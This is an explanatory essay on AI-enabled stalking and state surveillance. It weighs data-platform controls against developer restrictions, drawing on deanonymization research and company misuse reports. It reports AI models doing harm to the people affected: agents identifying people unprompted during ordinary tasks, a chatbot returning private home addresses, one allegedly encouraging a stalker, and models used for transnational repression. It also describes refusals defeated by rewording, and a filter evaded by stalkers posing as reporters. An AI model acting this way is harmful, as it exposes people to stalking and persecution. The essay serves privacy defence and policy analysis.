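# Preventing stalking and state surveillance with AI: controls at platforms versus restrictions on the tools

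## How AI surveillance tools work and who could limit them

AI surveillance tools are programs that use machine learning to find, identify or follow people from data such as photographs, online posts, phone locations and records of passing cars. Detectives use them in trafficking cases, and ordinary people use them to check whether a dating profile is genuine. Stalkers also use them to look for former partners, and governments use them to try to find out who runs an account that criticizes them.

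People could already do most of what AI surveillance tools do. A patient investigator could always read through a stranger's posts, note the employer and home town, and search for a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that does this for one to four dollars a person, using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The researchers attribute the system's power to its low cost, since a skilled human would have noticed the same clues. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at the AI company Anthropic, similarly says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes governments' spying cheaper without much changing whom they spy on.

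When searches take little money or effort, more people can be watched, and there is disagreement about who should prevent the abuse. Some would give the job to the platforms that hold people's data or host the tools, and some to the developers who build the tools. Others think the duty belongs to the people who do the watching, no matter who supplied their tools.

### One search, step by step

Deanonymization means putting a name to a pseudonymous account or linking it to the same person's other accounts. A forum user who has never given a name can still leave clues to their identity. Over four years, for example, their posts might mention a job in a hospital laboratory, a move between two cities and support for a small football club, and a couple might show their kitchen.

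The watcher first collects two sets of data, the posts themselves and profiles of named people to compare them with. Usually a program copies both from websites automatically, which is called scraping. The data platform, meaning any service that holds the posts, photos or profiles a watcher wants, is best placed to stop this. Here the data platforms are the forum and whichever social network the named profiles come from. A data platform can hide pages from visitors who have not logged in, set a rate limit (a cap on how many requests one account, key or address may make in a given time) and shut out accounts that copy too much.

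Personal data also comes from suppliers other than platforms. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, took billions of photos from Facebook, LinkedIn and other sites. It also spent nearly a million dollars trying to buy arrest records with mugshots and social security numbers, according to 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*. Data brokers compile and sell personal records, including home addresses.

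In the next step, extraction, a language model reads the four years of posts and condenses them into a page listing the person's probable age, profession, cities, hobbies and turns of phrase. A model that handles images can describe the kitchen in similar detail, including the tiles and the view from the window. The model developer, the company that trains a general AI model and often also serves it to users, can limit this step. It can train the model to refuse such work and forbid it in the usage policy, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do. But a request to summarise some posts looks much the same whether it comes from a stalker or a market researcher.

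The next step is to match the profile to a name. Lermen and colleagues' system converts each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that people with similar lives get similar numbers. In one experiment, they searched in reverse, starting with a named person and looking for that person's anonymous account. They used the embeddings to narrow about 89,000 forum users to the 100 closest matches. A language model then read those 100 profiles and picked one or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the system gives no answer.

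A tool maker is a company or person who builds a specific surveillance product, often on another company's model, and decides which databases it searches and who may buy it. A tool host is a service that runs someone else's tool or lets people download it, such as a cloud provider, an app store, a phone's operating system, or a repository of code or models. The host can delist the tool or close the maker's account.

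Finally, the watcher acts on the name by turning up at the target's door, publishing their address, opening a police file or pressuring their relatives. Most of the companies are no longer involved by this stage, which leaves the law and, where the watcher has one, an employer to restrain them. A tool's maker can sometimes still help the target. Apple's AirTags, small Bluetooth trackers for keys and bags, now alert people when an unknown tracker is travelling with them. Jason Nurse and Lisa Sugiura, who study cybercrime at two British universities, point out that Apple added the alert in an update, although many people thought the product should have had it from the start.

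### Right names and wrong names

A search can name the wrong person or fail to name anyone, and researchers measure these two errors separately. Precision is the share of the tool's identifications that are correct, while recall is the share of all true matches that the tool finds.

If a tool tries to identify the owners of 100 pseudonymous accounts, names someone for 50 of them and gets 45 right, its precision is 90% (45 of 50) and its recall is 45% (45 of 100). If it had to be more confident before answering, it might name only 20 people, all correctly, which would raise its precision to 100% and lower its recall to 20%. An agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on 338 users of the forum Hacker News reached 67% recall at 90% precision, but these users were open enough to have linked their real profiles, which probably made them easier to find.

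The numbers are very different when the watcher is searching a large group. Suppose a security service wants to find 100 protest organisers among a million accounts, and its software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. That is 9,999 false matches, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to an organiser. Whether the software is still useful depends on how willing the service is to question about 10,000 innocent people.

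Abuse detection, which means finding misuse from patterns in requests, accounts or network traffic, has the same problem with false alarms. If a company is looking for a few hundred abusive customers among millions, most of its alerts will be false unless its detector is very precise.

### The main kinds of tool

General chatbots and agents are the easiest tools to get. Agents are AI systems that can search the web and carry out many steps unaided. *Privacy concerns raised* (Cluley, 2025) describes how reporters at the news site Futurism gave Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 private individuals with little more than the word "address", and Grok returned home addresses. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, warns that a chatbot that withholds an address may still direct the user to a data broker that sells it.

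Photo geolocation tools use a picture's contents to work out where it was taken. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 general models and found them poor on generic street scenes but 61% accurate on images resembling social-media posts. *GEO-Detective* (2025) gives an agent extra tools and lets it reason in several steps. Specialist products can identify individual houses. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, describes company videos in which Raven, formerly GeoSpy, traces a photo of a bathroom to a specific holiday rental. In this example, the rental sites are the data platforms, Graylark Technologies makes the tool, and police in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade are among the customers.

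Face search compares a photo with a database of faces from the web. Clearview sells it to police, and FaceCheck.ID sells it to the general public. A visitor to FaceCheck.ID uploads a picture, ticks a box to accept the terms of use, and gets back social-media profiles and appearances on blogs and news sites.

Social-media monitoring tools follow many accounts at once. One of them, Tangles, can try to identify faces in images, gauge the sentiment of a target's posts and put accounts on a watch list, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Penlink, which sells Tangles, also sells Webloc, which shows which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else their owners have been.

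Licence-plate search draws on roadside cameras. Cameras from the US firm Flock Safety log billions of plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (2026). *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, describes an AI tool Flock is testing that often needs no plate number. An officer enters a place, a period and a behaviour, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that match. It can then link a plate to names, addresses, relatives and online accounts. Flock both runs the camera network and builds the search tool, so there is no outside data platform to appeal to.

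### The stalker and the state

A stalker typically has one target, already knows a good deal about that person, and may need only an address. Finding it takes few requests, so a limit of a thousand a day will not stop the stalker. Controls can help if they work against even a single request, such as having the tool refuse it, not selling the tool to the public, or not displaying addresses on the platform.

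Some of the harm involves no search, so limits on finding people would not prevent it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Stalking victims*, Brett Dadig, who pleaded guilty in March 2026, stalked and threatened 11 women while using a chatbot. The charging documents reportedly described ChatGPT as a "therapist" that encouraged him.

State surveillance is the monitoring of people by a government or its contractors. These watchers have many targets, as well as staff, money and often legal authority. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the US immigration agency ICE spent $2 million on the surveillance tools Tangles and Webloc in September 2025 and can query both without a warrant. They are two of many such tools available to ICE. 404 Media's *Leaked Document Shows the Surveillance Tech at ICE’s Fingertips* lists phone-location data, social-media monitoring and tools for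 undercover work online. Biometric Update, a trade publication, says several tools in the same inventory can reconstruct a person's movements.

A government can also get some of the information it wants without going through companies. The US system pools residents' personal information from separate government databases, where no platform's rate limit applies, according to University of Michigan STPP (2026), a public-policy programme. Government surveillance can also extend abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Chinese security bodies have used the company's model Claude to support transnational repression, which is a government's intimidation or silencing of exiles and diaspora communities abroad.

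A state's surveillance is most likely to be noticed because of its volume, if it is noticed at all. When a cluster of linked accounts produces daily reports on hundreds of people in one template, abuse detection can pick up the pattern and rate limits can slow the work. Refusing a single request is less effective, since a paid analyst can reword it or try another model.

The division between stalking and state surveillance is a simplification, and police officers with access to plate readers are the most common exception. *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that an officer allegedly ran more than 2,000 searches on an ex-girlfriend. *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (ABC News, 2026) describes a similar allegation against an officer in North Carolina. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham,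 2026), compiled for the Institute for Justice, a US public-interest law firm, lists more than 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, including romantic stalking. Officers who stalk someone this way use state equipment with a legitimate login, so checking who may use the tool doesn't stop them. A supervisor could spot 2,000 searches on one person, but only by reading the search log.

### Before use and during use

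Some companies belong on both the platform and developer sides of the debate. Anthropic trains Claude and also serves it to customers, so it can train the model to refuse requests, cap an account's requests and ban the account. These options include both the refusals that the developer camp asks for and the bans that the platform camp asks for. Flock similarly both holds data and makes tools.

It is better to group the controls by when they apply. A company decides what the tool can do and who may have it before anyone uses it, then applies limits, detection and bans during use.

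| Party | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Data platform | What a visitor can see without logging in; which data other companies may license | Rate limits, blocks on scrapers, account bans |
| Tool host | Review of an app before listing; checks on who rents servers | Delisting, closing the maker's account |
| Model developer | Refusal training; usage policy; the decision to release the model's files or keep them | Rate limits, abuse detection, account bans |
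| Tool maker | Which databases the tool searches; which customers may buy it | Search logs, audits, suspended logins |

Refusals are both a control set in advance and a control during use, since the developer trains them in beforehand and they take effect when a user makes a request. Other controls set in advance apply to every user alike, including both detectives investigating trafficking and stalkers, because nobody yet knows how each person will use the tool. Other controls during use can respond to what a person does, but they may come after the harm is done, and they work only while somebody can see the requests.

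When a model or tool runs on the user's own machines, as a local copy, its developer cannot see how it is used and has no account to ban. Anyone can download the files, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. A consultant used Claude to write a phone-interception platform for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform, which ran on local models. Klein told Axios that other users have also moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement hindered them. The developer of an open-weight model sets its limits before release, when it chooses what to train into the model, what to leave out and whether to publish the weights at all.

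## The case for making platforms responsible

Someone trying to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account can choose among dozens of language models and switch whenever one refuses. The account's posts are harder to replace, because often only one forum has them. The case for platform responsibility rests on this difference. If the forum keeps strangers from copying its users' posts in bulk, the choice of model matters less.

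Lermen and colleagues, who built the deanonymization system that costs one to four dollars a person, make the clearest recent version of the argument. In a blog post that accompanied their paper in February 2026, they call restricting data access the "most effective short-term mitigation" and recommend that platforms limit how fast programs can request user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. They say model developers could also train models to refuse deanonymization requests and monitor how customers use them, but they are pessimistic that developers can detect and block this kind of misuse.

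### The experiments

Lermen and colleagues call the four stages of their system extract, search, reason and calibrate. The last stage gives each guess a confidence score so that the system can withhold weak ones.

Such a system is hard to test on truly anonymous accounts, because nobody can check a guess unless the owner comes forward, and a correct guess would expose them. The researchers therefore worked mostly with people whose identity they could already establish. They found Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profile in their bio, used a language model to strip names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, and had the system try to match each account to its LinkedIn profile. For Reddit, they split each user's history in two, by community or by date, and treated the halves as separate accounts.

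The agent with unrestricted web search correctly named 226 of its 338 Hacker News users. Its precision was 90%, which implies about 25 wrong names. In the reverse search, the system looked through 89,000 accounts for those belonging to the people in 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of them, compared with 0.1% for an older method.

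That comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage. The older method dates from 2008, when Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public reviews. It needs structured data such as lists of ratings, so the researchers testing the new system had to adapt it to employers, cities and programming languages. They also ran a test better suited to the older method, matching Reddit users by the films they discussed. The new system still did better, but its recall was only 8.5% at 90% precision.

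The system's usefulness to a government that wants to search a whole platform depends on how recall changes as the pool of candidates grows. In the experiment that split Reddit histories by date, the researchers tested pools of up to 10,000 candidates and extrapolated the trend to a million. They estimate that the system would still find about 35% of its targets at 90% precision. A million is a hundred times the largest pool they tested, and they warn that the estimate has large margins of error.

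### Why recall may be overstated

Removing direct identifiers from the posts of someone who isn't hiding their identity doesn't make them read like the posts of someone who fears exposure. Lermen and colleagues accept that their results may overestimate success in the real world. A reader raised the same objection under their post on the forum LessWrong and suggested testing people who were trying to stay anonymous.

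The closest thing to such a test used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had redacted before publishing. The agent identified nine of the scientists. With no answer key, the researchers had to verify these matches by hand, so the true number of identifiable people is unknown. A single interview also contains much less text than years of forum posts, so the low figure can't be attributed to caution alone.

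How often the agent can identify people also depends on what they write about. In two small tests on Reddit, it named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people from a career forum for software engineers. Many of the engineers wrote about their field in general terms, so little set them apart once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers.

Most of the matching tests also guaranteed that the target was in the pool, which a real watcher can't know. The researchers estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, recall would fall to about 9% at 90% precision, so the system would still find some of those few matches.

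None of this preserves pseudonymity for ordinary users. Most pseudonymous users' only protection has been that nobody would spend hours or days investigating them. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Daniel Paleka, one of the study's lead researchers, says that anyone whose safety depends on this has lost that protection.

### Why the argument points to the data

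To stop these searches, a model developer would have to recognise them, but comparing summaries or picking the closest of a hundred profiles looks as ordinary as summarising posts. The developer may also see only part of the sequence. In the LinkedIn experiment, a Google model prepared the profiles for searching, an xAI model chose a candidate and an OpenAI model checked the choice.

Lermen and colleagues say that some agents refused to help, but that small changes to the prompt got round the refusals. In one Reddit experiment, the model that summarised people's comments declined to do so for 83 users because the posts contained inappropriate content, a reason unrelated to the purpose of the summaries.

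AI agents can identify people even when the user has no bad intention for a developer to detect. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymised file and a second source with overlapping details, along with either an ordinary analysis task or an explicit request to identify the person. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases when given the ordinary task, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked outright. An instruction to respect privacy could suppress this behaviour, but it also made the agents worse at their legitimate work. A filter for requests to identify someone would therefore miss many cases, and a stricter one would hinder analysts who aren't trying to identify anyone.

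Open-weight models make the developer's position even weaker, and the watcher need not lose much accuracy by using one. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) compared 15 configurations of AI models on a similar task, and two of the five most accurate used open-weight models.

A stalker or state agency needs data to analyze, whichever AI model it uses. Supporters of platform responsibility conclude that limits on data access apply equally to a monitored chatbot, a jailbroken one and one run locally. The platform can also act early, while the stalker or agency is still collecting posts and has not yet identified anyone.

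It is unrealistic to expect users to protect themselves. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, told CyberScoop that people who want a pseudonym "shouldn't all need to be experts" in evading a dedicated adversary. Lermen and colleagues advise individuals to think about each detail they share, since a city, a job and a niche hobby may together fit only one person. But few people could keep that up over years of casual posting, and users cannot control what friends and relatives post about them.

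Paleka doesn't think platforms should bear all the responsibility. He told CyberScoop that he generally opposes AI systems limiting their users, but he makes an exception here because one person's freedom ends where another's begins. The study supports making platforms responsible first in the short term, but not excusing everyone else.

### Is the data really a bottleneck?

In the most direct test, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit. They removed the direct identifiers and told AI agents to identify each person. Because they already knew each person's identity, they could see where a search failed.

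The agents failed mostly at retrieval. Even the best configuration turned up the right person for only 53.3% of the interviews, but once the right person appeared in a search result, the agents identified them in 91.2% of cases. Without web search, the open-weight model Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 12.3% of the interviews, down from 39.4%. These results are what one would expect if access to data were the main obstacle.

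In the same experiment, however, three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, named between 15% and 28% of the people without any search, using only what they had learned in training. Wen and Li estimate that for two of these models, a defence aimed only at retrievable evidence would still allow about half of the successful identifications. The people in the experiment had a public presence online, so the proportion would probably be lower for the general population.

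AI can sometimes identify a writer from style alone. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word draft of hers. The model named her without searching, and also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Stevens (2026) repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* and got the same result, though he describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet.

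Piper also tested the model on friends who had published little under their own names, and it failed to identify them. In some cases it named other members of their social circle, which is also harmful. So for now, the people most at risk of being identified from a model's memory are those who write a lot in public, and a typical forum user is safer.

A platform can do nothing about text that a model has already learned. It can only try to keep its users' posts out of future training data, by refusing to license them or blocking the programs that collect them. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training sets already include Hacker News and Reddit, though not LinkedIn profiles.

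It is also unclear which platform should be responsible when an agent combines data from many sources. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a later experiment by researchers from ETH Zurich and two other organisations. Their agent compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers for roughly $100 each. It started from a name and searched social networks, public registers, commercial databases and services that search leaked data. Some of the surprising finds came from old posts, file metadata or things that relatives had put online. No single platform could have prevented the agent from compiling these dossiers, and the operator of a leak-search service is unlikely to try.

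Pseudonymous posts are therefore much harder to get elsewhere than the named records they are matched against. A watcher who can't copy LinkedIn may find the same career history in a conference programme, a company website or a broker's database, but pseudonymous posts often exist only on the forum where the person wrote them. A forum with many pseudonymous members, such as Reddit, can thus do more to prevent bulk deanonymization than a professional network can, even though the network holds the names.

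The forum can do much less when the watcher already has the text. Piper expects companies will soon be able to paste a former employee's anonymous review into a chatbot and learn who wrote it. Reading one review takes only one page view, so limits on bulk collection would not prevent this.

### What limits might achieve

Lermen and colleagues tested none of the measures they recommend to platforms. In the paper, they write only that such measures "may reduce the severity of these attacks", a more cautious claim than the one in the blog post. How well real platforms enforce such limits is a separate question, but the study's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a successful limit would help.

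In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision was 55% when the pool held all 89,000 accounts and 63% when it held 10,000. If a watcher could copy only 10,000 of the accounts, chosen at random, the target would be among them about one time in nine, so the chance of finding that person would fall from 55% to about 7%. Matching would be slightly easier in the smaller pool, so all of the protection would come from the accounts the watcher couldn't copy.

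A real watcher would narrow the search rather than choose accounts at random. Someone looking for a nurse in Leeds would start with the nursing and Leeds forums, and might need to check only a few thousand accounts. A limit on volume protects people best when the watcher doesn't know where to look, as when a government wants to know which of a platform's users are its own citizens abroad.

Platforms could also limit how far back strangers can read a user's posts. In the film experiment, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had discussed only one film in both halves of their history, and 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more in both. Prolific posters may be easier to identify for other reasons, so hiding old posts might achieve less than this gap suggests. But it could help even against a stalker with a single target, whom a cap on the number of requests would hardly affect.

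According to the blog post, these measures raise the cost of large-scale attacks. How much that matters depends on the attacker's budget. At the study's prices, processing a list of 1,000 dissidents costs at most $4,000. Doubling that would make no difference to a security service, so an effective limit would have to make the data very slow to collect or block access to most of it.

### Copies already made

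Restricting access to data is useful only while the platform still controls it, and for many existing posts it no longer does. For the Reddit experiment that split histories by date, Lermen and colleagues downloaded publicly available collections of Reddit comments from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. A new rate limit at Reddit wouldn't have affected them or anyone else with the same files, and Reddit has no way to get the files back.

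The same experiment suggests that old copies lose their value slowly, even as people move house, change jobs and open new accounts. The researchers discarded a year of comments from the middle of each person's history, so the system had to match older posts with newer ones. It still identified about a third of the users at 99% precision. A watcher with an old archive could use it to recognise someone who had abandoned one account and started again under another name.

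Data can also become more revealing after its release, because the tools improve. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search histories with the users' names removed. Ko and colleagues gave 40 of them to an AI agent with web access. They chose histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred, and excluded any in which users had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people, and the researchers confirmed the identifications from public evidence. Nobody publishing data in 2006 could have tested it against such an agent.

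This objection is strongest for people who already have a long public history. Limits can still protect someone who joins a forum next year, and they can stop an archive from being updated. A watcher who holds every comment up to 2025 still has to collect the posts of an account opened in 2027 before matching it to anything.

### The cost to the communities

Platforms could protect users better by showing strangers less, but Lermen and colleagues concede that the data their system uses "is the very data that makes online communities worthwhile". A forum that hides its archive from visitors also hides it from newcomers whose questions it already answers and from researchers who study what people say there.

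Editing the posts would be no easier. Wen and Li tried several ways of disguising 143 of their interviews. After standard software masked named entities, such as people, places and organisations, at least one AI attacker could still identify 85.3% of the subjects from ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a span of years. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the attackers' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but it made the interviews untrue.

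A forum could hardly do that to its members. Someone who asks strangers for advice about a rare illness or a dispute with the only large employer in town has to include the details that make the advice useful, and those details often identify them.

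## The case for making developers restrict their tools

Model developers can restrict what their models do with forum posts without changing the posts themselves. If a forum made the identifying details in its members' posts vaguer, it would spoil the advice they came for. When the developer restricts the model instead, newcomers can still use the archive, and in principle only people trying to identify the forum's members lose anything.

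People who want developers to act also point out that developers make surveillance cheaper and earn money from it. A government that wanted to watch its exiles used to need trained analysts, software engineers and people who could read the exiles' languages. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) argues that AI can now do part of that work. Developers earn money from abusive customers until they notice the abuse and close the accounts.

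A developer can also see more than a data platform can. When a program copies 500 posts from a forum, the forum's operator can't tell whether someone is training a spam filter or compiling a file on a dissident. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives both the posts and the instructions for what to do with them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company's investigators review suspicious activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it shows that a developer can ban many accounts, but not how many of them were used to watch someone.

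There are also far fewer developers than websites. The agent that compiled dossiers on volunteers drew on too many sources for any one platform to stop it, but the developer of the model it ran on could have refused the job. When a model identifies a writer from memory, only its developer could have prevented it.

Still, a developer's decision restricts only its own customers, and Lermen and colleagues doubted that developers could recognise such work. Pundyk and colleagues suggest a way to address that problem, as part of a wider set of demands.

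### What the Citizen Lab researchers want

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen are researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital surveillance. They wrote their commentary for Just Security, an online law and policy journal, in October 2026, a month after Anthropic reported that state-linked customers had used Claude for surveillance. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, explains their reasoning.

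The case for restricting the tools starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to address human rights harms they are involved in, so a company can have a duty to address harm it didn't intend. The principles aren't a treaty and carry no penalties, but *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all said the principles inform their business practices.

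Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate threat from domestic surveillance and influence operations. They ask them to act on disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and preserving evidence.

On disclosure, they praise the detail in Anthropic's report and suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may encounter similar operations. Without a standard form of reporting, outsiders cannot compare the companies. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic says it hopes its findings will help other developers recognise the same patterns, but such findings can help only if companies publish them.

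Notifying the people targeted is harder. Google and Apple already warn their own users about state-backed attacks, but an exile whose posts a security bureau has pasted into Claude may never have had a Claude account, and the developer might know only a nickname. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. These warnings would have to be specific to be useful. In earlier interviews with people affected by digital repression, the researchers found that the threats led people to censor themselves and withdraw from advocacy. A vague announcement that someone is watching the diaspora could have the same effect.

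*生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the digest's Chinese edition, reports that the researchers want companies to keep detailed incident records, including data on who was responsible. These records could be needed as evidence in court, since digital repression has sometimes escalated to physical harm, and some of those cases have led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. A developer that bans an account and deletes its contents may destroy the best record of who ordered a search. But the records also hold personal information about the targets, and the researchers accept that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains contested.

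The digest found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI by 8 November. The evidence behind the proposals is also narrow. Every case in the commentary comes from Anthropic's report, which covers only what one company could detect between January and July 2026. Anthropic has limited confidence in some of its attributions. The cases are good evidence of how watchers use a model, but they can't show how common such use is.

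### Flagging combinations of tasks

Pundyk and colleagues suggest that developers look for customers who combine four tasks: monitoring social media, working out where people are, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their political leanings. Vulnerabilities could include debts, or relatives whom the government can still reach. A filter for words such as "dissident" or "interrogate" would miss a contractor who asks for a summary of yesterday's posts from 40 accounts, and it would flag exile groups, which often use those words.

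Looking for all four tasks together can flag far fewer innocent customers than looking for just one. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people engaged in transnational repression, and each task appears in 5% of the ordinary accounts. Flagging accounts for a single task would catch about 50,000 innocent customers. If the tasks were unrelated to each other, only about six ordinary accounts would show all four.

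In practice the tasks tend to go together. A newsroom investigating a militia might monitor its members' posts, geolocate their videos and note their politics. If one ordinary account in 1,000 combined all four tasks, the developer would flag about 1,000 innocent customers along with, at most, the 100 it was looking for. Most alerts would still be false, so automatic bans would be a mistake, but a team of investigators could review 1,100 accounts by hand, but not 50,000. Reporters rarely need a list of someone's debts, so profiling vulnerabilities is probably the strongest sign of abuse among the four tasks.

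A watcher can defeat the method by dividing the tasks among several accounts or companies, and anyone who reads the proposal knows which tasks to separate. Anderljung and Hazell observe that detection often works best when few people know its details, as with speed cameras. This gives developers a reason to publish what they find but not how they find it. The method also has a drawback for ordinary customers, since a developer can spot combinations of tasks only by connecting what each customer asks over days or weeks.

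### When a restriction is worth its cost

Almost any restriction will stop some people who have good reasons for what they are doing. Anderljung and Hazell, who study AI governance, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the legitimate uses caught)

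The value ratio is the total harm a tool does divided by the total good it does. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm a restriction prevents divided by the share of the good it blocks. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the good lost, so a restriction with a product above 1 does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit the harm after misuse has occurred, or to punish the person responsible, because more facts are available by then. A developer who sees a question about how to hack a network often can't tell whether it came from a criminal or a security professional, but a court can look at what the person did with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think restrictions on a tool are easiest to defend when such later measures fall short, the potential harm is large, and the restriction doesn't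 affect most legitimate users.

### Working it through for photo geolocation

Reporters use photo geolocation to check whether an image of an explosion comes from the city its poster claims, but a stalker can use it to find a former partner's new flat. General AI models can often locate photos well enough for either purpose, so the user may not need a specialist product.

Suppose that out of 1,000 requests to locate a photo, 990 are legitimate and ten come from stalkers. Suppose also that each legitimate answer does one unit of good and each successful search by a stalker does 50 units of harm. These figures are invented, and the 50 especially is a guess. If every search succeeds, the stalkers' searches do 500 units of harm and the others do 990 units of good, so the value ratio is about 0.5. The table compares four ways the developer's restrictions might work out.

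| Restriction | Harm prevented | Value lost | Harm prevented ÷ value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 500 | 990 | 0.5 |
| Filter that stops 80% of stalkers and 4% of other users | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| The same filter once most stalkers pose as reporters, so that it stops 10% of them | 50 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Name only the town, for everyone, removing 90% of the harm and 30% of the value | 450 | 297 | 1.5 |

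On these numbers, a blanket refusal does more harm than good, even with the harm of stalking set at 50 times the benefit of verification. The filter works very well until stalkers learn to word their requests to get past it, because its success depends on how well the model can recognise a stalker.

A tool that names only the town avoids that problem, because nobody has to guess why a user is asking. But it would frustrate a reporter trying to establish whether a missile hit a hospital or the barracks next door. If this restriction removed 60% of the value of legitimate requests instead of 30%, the last ratio would fall to about 0.8. A developer could instead withhold precise locations only for photos taken inside private homes. This would spare most journalism, because reporters seldom need those locations to verify news events, but it would hinder a detective trying to find the room in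 a trafficker's photo.

The harm figure could be much higher for state surveillance. Tech Policy Press's *How AI is powering transnational repression* describes self-censorship becoming normal among people who fear surveillance, so it also harms exiles whose photos nobody searched. Legitimate uses have wider benefits too, since one verified photo of an atrocity can inform millions of readers.

Measures taken after a tool has been misused may not be enough. A stalker's victim may learn of the search only when the stalker appears at the door. Police can then arrest the stalker, but the stalker will still know the address, and the victim may have to move. Such measures are even weaker against a foreign government. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), a notice of an article by Anstis and Michaelsen, identifies legal immunity, territorial limits on jurisdiction and geopolitical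 interests as obstacles to holding the perpetrators to account. The argument for restricting the tool in advance is therefore stronger for states than for stalkers, although states are also better able to pay for another tool.

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting AI that can design toxins is worthwhile even if determined people can evade the restriction, as long as it leaves fewer people able to do harm. They acknowledge that users with full access to a model can often disable its safeguards, and that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code was enough. Their argument also applies to photo geolocation, since many stalkers would probably not go to the trouble of setting up their own model.

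### What Anthropic's usage policy forbids

A developer has to turn such judgments into rules that customers can follow. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is one example, and its current version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and they draw partly on surveillance misuse the company saw over the previous year.

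Under the rule on tracking, customers may not target or track a person without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications or associations. The rule also covers analysing data that someone collected earlier, so a customer can't get round it by buying old location records from a broker.

Anthropic's rule on deanonymization depends on purpose. Customers may not identify or locate people from pseudonymous activity, or compile dossiers on them, in order to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". If a novelist asks which reviewer keeps panning her books, whether she is breaking the rule depends on what she means to do with the name. Anthropic can ban her under the rule if she turns out to be planning harassment, but the rule is less helpful in deciding whether the model should answer her first question.

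The section also bans inferring a person's politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and finding content to censor on behalf of a government. It allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, and analysis of aggregated or anonymised data. It also permits content moderation, authorised security research and journalism, provided they don't serve a prohibited purpose. Because of that condition, it is unclear whether a reporter may track a minister's private flights without the minister's consent.

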